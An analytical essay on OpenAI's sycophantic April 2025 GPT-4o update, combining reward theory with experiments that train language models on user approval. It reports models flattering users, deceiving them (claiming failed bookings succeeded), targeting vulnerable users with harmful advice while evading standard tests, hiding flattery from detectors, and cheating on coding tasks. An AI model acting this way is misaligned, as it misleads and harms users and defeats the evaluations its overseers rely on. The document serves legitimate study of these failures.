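The reported facts broadly fit Shear's argument. OpenAI's teams blamed the flattery on training with exchanges that users liked, and users in the A/B test both preferred HH and returned to it more. But the argument seems too strong as a universal rule. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI also trained earlier versions of GPT-4o on users' preferences, and those versions flattered people less than HH did. The result must depend a good deal on how much weight users' reactions get and what other rewards counteract them.

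HH's manipulation was also clumsy. To Vima quotes a user on X who asked ChatGPT whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. It told him that he might be "closer to that than you realize". People were soon baiting it into such answers for fun. The clumsiness is only partly reassuring, because users had liked the same model in the A/B test. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, also warned Goldman that a company that trains a model to stop flattering people might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Users would then stop complaining while the flattery continued.

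### Careless testing, or a deeper fault

Other critics focused less on the reward than on how the model got through OpenAI's checks. After the second postmortem, Adler said he hoped OpenAI would build an evaluation for every goal in its Model Spec. John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought this was one of the most obvious precautions the company could have taken. Some critics considered even that inadequate. They argued that OpenAI tests for particular failures someone has thought to list, so the next unlisted failure will get through in the same way. They wanted expert testers to have the power to delay a launch until the company had either found out what was bothering them or persuaded them that it didn't matter.

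That is a sensible rule, and it would probably have stopped HH. But sycophancy was already a known failure. OpenAI had a written rule against it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy evaluations was under way when HH came out. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched before it had finished building a test for a problem it knew about, which is harder to excuse than not foreseeing the problem, though easier to fix.

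Pressman's main complaint was that the second postmortem did not contain enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the episode was a slip in deployment or an emergency. He had the same complaint about Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been cheating on coding tasks. He joked that both companies might be idiots, or they might be taking every reasonable precaution, which he counted as the *bad* news. The second possibility is worse because a careless company can be more careful next time, but nobody has a ready remedy if a company was careful and its model still came out wrong.

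The Times investigation largely answered Pressman's complaint about the release decision. Outsiders now know which team objected, roughly what it objected to, and which results outweighed the objection. They also know that OpenAI lacked a test that a smaller competitor had built three years earlier. All this looks like carelessness, which by Pressman's reasoning is fairly good news. His complaint still stands for the training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much weight users' reactions had, or whether a careful engineer could have predicted that this much weight would overwhelm the rewards that opposed flattery.

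### Intent, indifference and inability to measure

People arguing about blame often conflate three claims. The first is that OpenAI wanted a flattering model. The second is that people there knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the model flattered users, and did not care enough to stop it. The third is that they would have stopped it if they had been able to measure it.

Summaries of the Times investigation show how easily these merge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates" and that Model Behavior "warned against the release". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more narrowly that the team said HH felt off, and that OpenAI chose it because it had done better on users' preferences and return rate. They also wrote that the company had destabilised some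 users "inadvertently". Goedecke's term "dark pattern" can cause a similar confusion. It usually refers to a design that tricks people into acting against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel, and designers usually do this on purpose.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made the most direct claim that the sycophancy was intentional. The Decoder reported him as saying that when ChatGPT's memory was introduced, the plan was to let people see and edit the profiles it built of them. But he said people were "ridiculously sensitive" to lines such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the profiles had to be hidden. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he wrote. He admitted that his own profile had upset him too.

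If Parakhin is right, someone deliberately trained ChatGPT to flatter people, though apparently to avoid hurting their feelings and not to get them hooked. But he had worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI, and he did not explain how he knew OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy and the objections of its own behaviour team count against his account. The quick withdrawal is much weaker evidence, because a company facing that much ridicule would probably have withdrawn even a deliberately flattering model. The public evidence so far shows that OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT and come back to it, but not that it wanted to achieve this through flattery.

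The case that OpenAI was indifferent to the risks is stronger. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had worried years earlier about people's dependence on Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Georgetown Law notes that on 15 April 2025, ten days before fully releasing HH, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment, though no public evidence links that decision to the update.

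The choice to launch HH is ambiguous, since the people who made it may have thought the testers were fussing about tone. The choice to restore GG is harder to defend that way. By then the whole company knew that sycophancy was a serious problem, and Altman had said publicly that it affected more than one update. OpenAI had a decent short-term excuse, because it needed to replace HH within a day or so and GG was better, but that excuse gets weaker the longer GG stayed in use. "Indifference" may still be too harsh a word. OpenAI did care about reducing flattery, but it cared more about keeping the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

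Lambert put the third claim most plainly when he wrote that OpenAI "could not measure a signal" that the model was weird. This isn't literally true, because Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions for sycophancy, one of them Anthropic's, and OpenAI could have run either. But they might not have caught HH. Anthropic's questions test whether a model echoes a user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, while much of the trouble with HH was gushing praise and validation. OpenAI would have needed to build a new test to measure that kind of sycophancy, which mattered most in April.

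Lambert also suggested that staff might not have noticed the problem in their own use of ChatGPT because many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so they seldom see what an ordinary user sees. This may well be true of researchers and managers, but the Model Behavior team was responsible for noticing such problems and did notice this one.

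If the main problem in April was that OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, the evaluations it promised should do much to fix it. Model Behavior could have set a bad sycophancy score against HH's return rate, which might have stopped the launch. But the people in charge would still have had to decide how many returning users they were willing to lose for a less flattering model.

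## Theory: how a ratings reward can produce flattery

Without an ablation from OpenAI, outsiders can't measure what the thumbs signal did. They can use theory to answer the narrower question of whether a reward built from ratings could make a model flatter people even though the rewards that oppose flattery stay in place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on a reward makes a model agree with mistaken users more often than before.

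### How training changes the odds of an answer

A language model has many possible answers to a prompt, each with some probability, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the answers with higher rewards. Engineers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, because otherwise it tends to find strange text that scores well and reads badly. Shapira and colleagues describe this as maximising

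expected reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which is the model after supervised fine-tuning and just before reinforcement learning. The optimisation pressure is β. The model barely changes when β is small, but when β is large, training increases reward almost regardless of how far the model moves from its starting point.

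This problem has an exact solution. Write π₀(y|x) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. The best possible trained model gives that answer with probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(βr(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales. If β is 2, an answer that earns one point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 7.4.

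Now suppose the prompt reveals a mistaken belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the chance of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

where the covariance runs over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones, and agreement rises in exactly those cases. Under weak optimisation e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition becomes simpler: agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average.

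The size of the change also depends on the starting model. The formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting chance of agreement, so training changes little when the model almost always or almost never agrees. For example, training is unlikely to teach ChatGPT to agree that Paris is in Spain. It could have more effect on whether ChatGPT agrees that a stranger's business plan will work, because the starting chance there is presumably less extreme.

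### Diluting the primary reward

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the problem OpenAI described. A user presents a flawed plan and calls it sound. Before reinforcement learning, the model agrees 30% of the time, and β is 2. The primary reward scores a correcting answer 1.0 higher than an agreeing one, while the thumbs signal scores an agreeing answer 1.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the combined reward gives agreement an advantage of 1.5w − (1 − w), or 2.5w − 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, by e raised to twice that advantage.

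| Weight of the thumbs signal | Advantage of agreeing in the combined reward | Chance of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 41% |

The primary reward scores the correction 1.0 higher in every row. The thumbs signal only reduces the primary reward's influence, as in OpenAI's explanation.

At a weight of 0.2, the model still agrees less after training than before, so engineers comparing those two versions would see an improvement. But it agrees nearly three times as often as a previous release that had no thumbs signal (14% versus 5%). A test for sycophancy therefore needs to compare a candidate with both the last release and its own starting point.

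More optimisation pressure isn't always harmful, because it moves the model further in whichever direction the balance of rewards favours. Doubling β to 4 raises agreement from 41% to 54% when the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, but cuts it from 14% to 5% when the weight is 0.2.

This can happen even if nobody turns the primary reward down. If engineers left it at full strength and added the thumbs signal on top, agreement would start to rise above 30% once the new signal had two-thirds of the primary reward's weight, the same ratio as 0.4 to 0.6. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. When they raised the weight on users' heart reactions and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, helpfulness scores fell by 4% and then by 16%.

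### From clicks to a reward

Whether 1.5 is a realistic advantage depends on how people's judgements become rewards. When raters compare pairs of answers, engineers usually fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, in which the chance of preferring one answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is that answer's reward minus the other's. Under this model, an advantage of 1.5 corresponds to people choosing the agreeing answer 82% of the time.

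That is a strong preference. If people chose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, its advantage would be 0.2, and the thumbs signal would need more than 83% of the total weight to push agreement above its starting level. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest average preference for agreeable responses in public data. So if dilution explains the April update, either ChatGPT users who rate responses like agreement more than those raters did, or OpenAI gave their ratings a lot of weight, or the primary reward penalized flattery only weakly. The comparison is rough because engineers can rescale a reward before combining it with others.

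Clicks also differ from paired comparisons, in which the same rater judges two answers to the same question, so only the answers differ. If Lambert is right that OpenAI trained a reward model on single clicks, that model learned from answers to different questions, rated by different people. Suppose users click thumbs-up in friendly chats and thumbs-down in failed debugging sessions. The reward model may learn that a warm tone predicts approval, and reinforcement learning will then encourage warmth in debugging sessions too, where tone did not affect whether the user was satisfied.

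Even with paired comparisons, a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. They also show that average reward can mislead when optimisation is strong, because e^(βr) weights the highest rewards most heavily.

Both effects appear in another invented example. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful, and people prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth gushes, and people prefer it only 2% of the time. If corrections get a reward of 0, tactful agreement gets about 0.41 and gushing about −3.9, so agreeing answers average slightly less than corrections. Yet with β at 2 and this as the only reward, training raises agreement from 30% to 46%. It nearly eliminates the gushing answers but makes the tactful ones more common. Thumbs-down clicks on absurd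 flattery could therefore leave a model that flatters more often but less noticeably, which is close to what Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, warned about.

### When the user is also the rater

John Schulman suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The theory includes a similar idea, which Shapira and colleagues call the author-coupling conjecture. They suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, even without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and choose the answer that seems correct.

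The second reason matters much more when users rate answers to their own prompts. Suppose that one person in five holds some misconception, and that everyone prefers the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time. If a prompt expresses the misconception and strangers rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 32% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the answer that corrects it about 0.75 more reward. If the people who wrote such prompts rate the answers instead, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons and gets about 1.4 more reward than the correction, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

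Thumbs clicks always have this defect, because only the user can click. How much it matters probably varies by subject. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes that ChatGPT was wrong, whereas someone with a mistaken belief about a friend's motives may never find out. Some people also state a belief because they want someone to check it.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and Schulman called the question understudied. OpenAI could test it by asking independent raters to judge a sample of the responses that users had rated, with the users' permission. If the independent raters liked agreement much less than the users did, OpenAI would know that part of the thumbs signal depended on who was rating.

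### Testing the theory on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which they added a user's mistake. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges a previous answer and asks whether the model is sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human preferences.

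Answers that agreed with the user earned higher rewards on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes. Training on these rewards should make the model more willing to correct users on most prompts, where truthful answers earned more, but it risks teaching the model to flatter users on the rest.

The researchers then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This changes no weights, but a larger N selects more strongly for reward, much as a larger β does. On prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, a larger N produced more agreement, and on the other prompts it produced less. The answers came from a different model from the ones used to measure the preference, which makes the result more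 convincing. The researchers also found that one publicly available model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, reports that people and preference models tend to prefer truthful answers, but not reliably. The researchers made a less sycophantic version of the preference model for the company's Claude 2 chatbot by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. They then used best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. The ordinary preference model led to less truthful answers than the modified version.

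The experiment by Shapira and colleagues is better evidence for their mechanism than for any particular account of what happened in April. It used questions with right answers, while HH, the April model, did much of its damage by praising people and validating their feelings. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. The instructions that produced agreeing answers may also have made those answers more encouraging or less hedged, so some of the measured preference could be for style rather than agreement. The theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no company has.

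### Why an easy reward can beat its weight

The assumption of perfect optimisation matters most when a model has several rewards. In the worked example, the weights and reward differences fully determine the result. Real training runs stop early, and a model may learn to satisfy one reward long before another. Lambert had this in mind when he wrote that reinforcement learning always climbs the simplest reward. He has since put it more cautiously, and in the slides for *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF he calls it his "intuition" that the easiest objective always wins. In the lecture, he also notes that the April training run "looked healthy" on OpenAI's metrics.

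*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained an open model on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another, much easier to earn, for staying within a length limit. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often the model broke the limit, but at 0.25 it clearly did so more often on a set of hard problems. In a smaller model, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness initially fell.

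Weights matter, but a reward that is easy to earn can influence a model more than its weight suggests. Praise is probably easy to learn, since a model can add a compliment to almost any answer, whereas finding the flaw in a business plan requires understanding the plan. If so, a thumbs signal with a modest weight could have increased flattery more than the table would lead us to expect. The evidence is indirect because it comes from a length limit, which is a much simpler target than a user's approval.

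Liu and colleagues found that giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than adjusting the weights. With their preferred training method, this raised accuracy on the hard problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. OpenAI could similarly count a predicted thumbs-up only when a response passed a threshold on the primary reward. Han and colleagues suggest a similar condition for heart reactions. Such a condition would help only as far as the primary reward can detect flattery.

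### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. That model should therefore keep as much as possible of what else ordinary training teaches.

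In the worked example, with a thumbs weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 and lowers agreement from 41% to 30%. That guarantee is rather modest, because the primary reward alone had reduced agreement to 5%, and returning to that level would take a penalty of 1.25. To undo the damage from a new reward, a company would have to aim for less agreement than the starting model showed.

Detecting agreement with a false belief is harder. Someone has to know that the belief is false, which is feasible for trivia but often impossible for a user's account of a quarrel with his sister. Users also imply beliefs without stating them, and a model penalized for such agreement may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect detector might not reduce unearned praise, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the amount a model praises can change while the amount it agrees stays the same.

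Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one.

### The A/B test as a second optimiser

Choosing between finished models by A/B test is also a form of optimisation. If a company releases only the updates that bring more users back, it keeps those updates and builds later work on them. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 works similarly, because it strengthens the attempts that succeed and leaves the rest alone. Making a model more useful will bring users back, but that is hard. It may be easier to make the model flatter them, offer to continue at the end of every answer, or admit ignorance less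 often.

Selection by A/B test is much weaker than training, however. A yes-or-no decision about releasing an update conveys at most one bit of information, so five such decisions convey at most five bits. By comparison, Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps with 128 prompts in each, and kept the best of four responses to each prompt. Picking one of four responses conveys up to two bits, so the rewards could provide around 2.5 million bits over the whole run.

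Choosing among several candidate models adds a little information, up to 2.3 bits for one choice from five and up to 4.3 bits for one from twenty. This is best-of-N selection again, applied to whole models instead of answers. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, on average, and the best of twenty about 1.9. This selection increases flattery only to the extent that more flattering candidates tend to score higher in the test.

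But counting bits can understate the effect of a choice. Suppose four of OpenAI's recipes for the April update differed only in the weight of the thumbs signal, and produced the four models in the table. If test users preferred agreement, the model that agrees 41% of the time would beat the one that agrees 5% of the time in the A/B test. Choosing one of four models conveys only two bits, but it selects the result of an entire training run. OpenAI has not said whether its candidates differed in this way.

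The number of tests also matters, because even weak selection could gradually change how ChatGPT behaves if OpenAI tests many small changes in quick succession and keeps those that bring users back. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and made Statsig's founder head of technology for OpenAI's applications.

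## Experiments that train models on user approval

OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-4o trained with and without the thumbs signal. Other researchers have run roughly similar comparisons, mostly on smaller models and with other forms of approval. Some also looked for causes of flattery unrelated to approval.

### What people's choices reward

About 18 months before the April update, Anthropic tested whether people's choices between responses favor sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. Crowdworkers had already picked the response they preferred in each pair, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict those choices from the features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences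 was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that crowdworkers preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

They also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, and two kinds increased. Claude's feedback on an argument came to depend more on whether the user claimed to like it, and Claude more often went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the poetry errors became less common. The preference model's effect on this error therefore depended on the starting model and the method. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and the researchers had no version of it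 trained without human preferences for comparison.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a modest average preference for agreement in public data, but the preference was much stronger in some cases. One of their sources was Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see two models' answers and vote for one. The winning answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. It also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

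Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do. In a dataset designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries leaned slightly the other way on invalid moral claims, by 2.3 points. The difference may come from who was voting, what they were asked to judge or which conversations each dataset contained. Whatever the cause, a company could check its preference data, find little overall bias towards agreement, and still have data that favours siding with users in their quarrels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these votes to see whether it would learn to side with users.

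### A vulnerable minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that can learn from good and bad examples that aren't paired. They repeated the process with conversations from the new model until the ratings stopped rising.

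Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, where its flight-booking tool always failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with political views, however extreme.

These results were partly built into the experiment, because the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such replies and a good enough optimiser was likely to find them. In one setting, which the researchers themselves called unrealistic, users who took up a harmful habit such as smoking enjoyed the experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

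The researchers also tried making only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Less predictably, the model learned to tell the two groups apart, giving harmful encouragement to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else. At first the gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints and left other differences between the groups. Because a single model treated the two groups differently, this comparison is also better controlled than a simple before-and-after test.

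ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so two per cent would have been 10 million people, though nobody knows what share of real users would reward bad advice in this way. The April model, HH, flattered people indiscriminately, which seems to be a different failure, and users were posting examples within a day. A model that flattered only people who liked flattery would probably have done even better in the A/B test and provoked fewer complaints.

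A model needs information about people to single them out, and Williams and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT's memory could supply it. They suggested that users might, even by accident, train a model through their feedback to behave harmfully only when given their own profile.

The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so an evaluator relying on those scores would have overestimated how much the safeguard helped. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model could train on them. This often helped, but the booking model switched from lying about bookings to the subtler tactic of talking users out of their trips, for instance by bringing up the weather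 at their destination.

Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Williams and colleagues ran their models through a toxicity test and the sycophancy tests published by Sharma and colleagues, and the scores often barely changed. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The test prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. An AI judge could recognise the more blatant cases when it read responses to the training prompts, but usually only the company that trained a model has those prompts. OpenAI's promised sycophancy evaluations could miss similar behaviour if they use generic prompts with no memory attached.

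Similar problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. A bigger difference from GPT-4o is that the main experiments had no separate reward for accuracy or safety to offset the users' ratings, so they show what training on approval can do when little else restrains the model.

### Whether simulated audiences mislead

Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones, so training on them could exaggerate the problem. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared the two directly in one test. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two messages. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages, and in one version also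 trained it to predict the audience's stated reasons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for faults. The table gives results for the version with reasons.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
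| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less honest in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases in dishonesty were small in absolute terms. The largest, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

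Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no additional customers, so the pursuit of approval may not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Training a model on its own messages might make it embellish more, regardless of which messages the researchers keep. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have tested this, but El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones.

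Human participants saw pairs of Llama's sales pitches and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. On this task, the simulated customers had chosen it at nearly the same rate, 55.9%.

Choosing a phone case is very different from asking a chatbot whether to stop taking medication. But the simulated users who rewarded validation in the therapy experiment are somewhat realistic, since *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that real people also prefer and trust validating answers.

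### Hearts from real users

The closest experiment to the missing ablation comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets people add a heart to a message. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's responses to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. In a live test, each version answered at least a million user prompts.

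| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues write that they achieved gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% gain lost about a sixth of its helpfulness score. The gain is also small in absolute terms, because users put a heart on about one message in 1,000 before the extra training and about 1.3 in 1,000 after it. The test can't show whether people were happier with the messages that got no heart.

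The goodbyes are an example of proxy failure. People often use a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have received a heart. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye to people who were still talking, and in one conversation it did so in every reply. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

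HH had almost the opposite fault, since OpenAI's testers thought it was too eager to keep conversations going. The side effects of training on approval therefore vary with when people click, and people may click thumbs-up at quite different moments than they add a heart.

Training on heart reactions did make the model's tone more positive, with more exclamation marks, which is closer to what happened in April. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual responses, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

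Meta's researchers did not report whether the three versions differed in factual accuracy or sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had released their sycophancy tests in 2023, and running them on three finished models would have taken little computing compared with the training runs, which each used 256 high-end chips for a day or two. With those scores, Meta could have come close to answering the question OpenAI left open.

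Han and colleagues also trained a reward model on single ratings from a public dataset, much as Lambert suspects OpenAI did with its clicks. It was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on paired comparisons. They then used their heart predictor to score ten earlier chatbot models on a fixed set of prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions in live tests. If OpenAI's reward model predicted thumbs-up clicks nearly as well, the company could have learned little new from the clicks in its A/B test.

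### When higher engagement hides the fault

A second team at Meta used clicks more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team openly set out to raise engagement, but its main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which responses were more engaging. It found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and called their effective use in reinforcement learning an open research question. In the end, the team used its thumbs-up predictor only to help select example responses for supervised fine-tuning.

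Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which lowered active users' engagement with the characters by 2.9%. The reward model rated version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against the reward model, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

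This safeguard works for a model that gets high scores from the reward model but then does poorly with users. HH also did well with users, so a drop in engagement would not have exposed it. A large gap between its scores on different sets of prompts might have, but OpenAI has not published such scores.

Over the 15 versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. It may well be one for a character in a chat app, but it would be a fault in a model that people ask to criticise their business plans. The metrics the team considered most significant included preachiness and needless refusals, but not sycophancy.

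The characters also got worse at mathematics and programming. By version 7, the model scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 86.0%. User clicks can't explain much of this, since version 7 was the last one the team developed before the public launch.

### Flattery without an approval reward

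Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that training on preferences is not the main source of sycophancy. They studied three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested the copies for abandoning correct answers under pressure, echoing users' opinions, and the social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues had measured. In nine comparisons of a model before and after preference training, sycophancy rose in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, the model already had at least 92% of its later sycophancy score by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

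After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with the user's opinion came in the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers whose correctness can be checked automatically, rather than in preference training. The model sided with the user 79.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% after the final stage.

This is good evidence that a sycophantic model need not have learned the habit from human approval. It is weaker evidence about the April update, because none of the three models trained on a large stream of clicks from its own users. Yang and colleagues also studied where a model's sycophancy comes from, which doesn't explain why HH was noticeably worse than the version it replaced, since both had been through supervised fine-tuning. Their result does suggest that the fresher data OpenAI listed among its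 changes played a role. If some of that data went into fine-tuning and contained gushing answers, the model could have learned to gush directly from them.

Removing gushing answers from the training data may not prevent sycophancy either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data in which the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones, 5.93% of the time against 6.41%. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A company that searched such data for obvious flattery would find very little to remove, but training on it could still make a model more sycophantic, depending on which two models had written the chosen and rejected responses.

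AI judges can create the same pressure without any user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a judge that followed those instructions, and trained a matching version with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap grew steadily during training. However, the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

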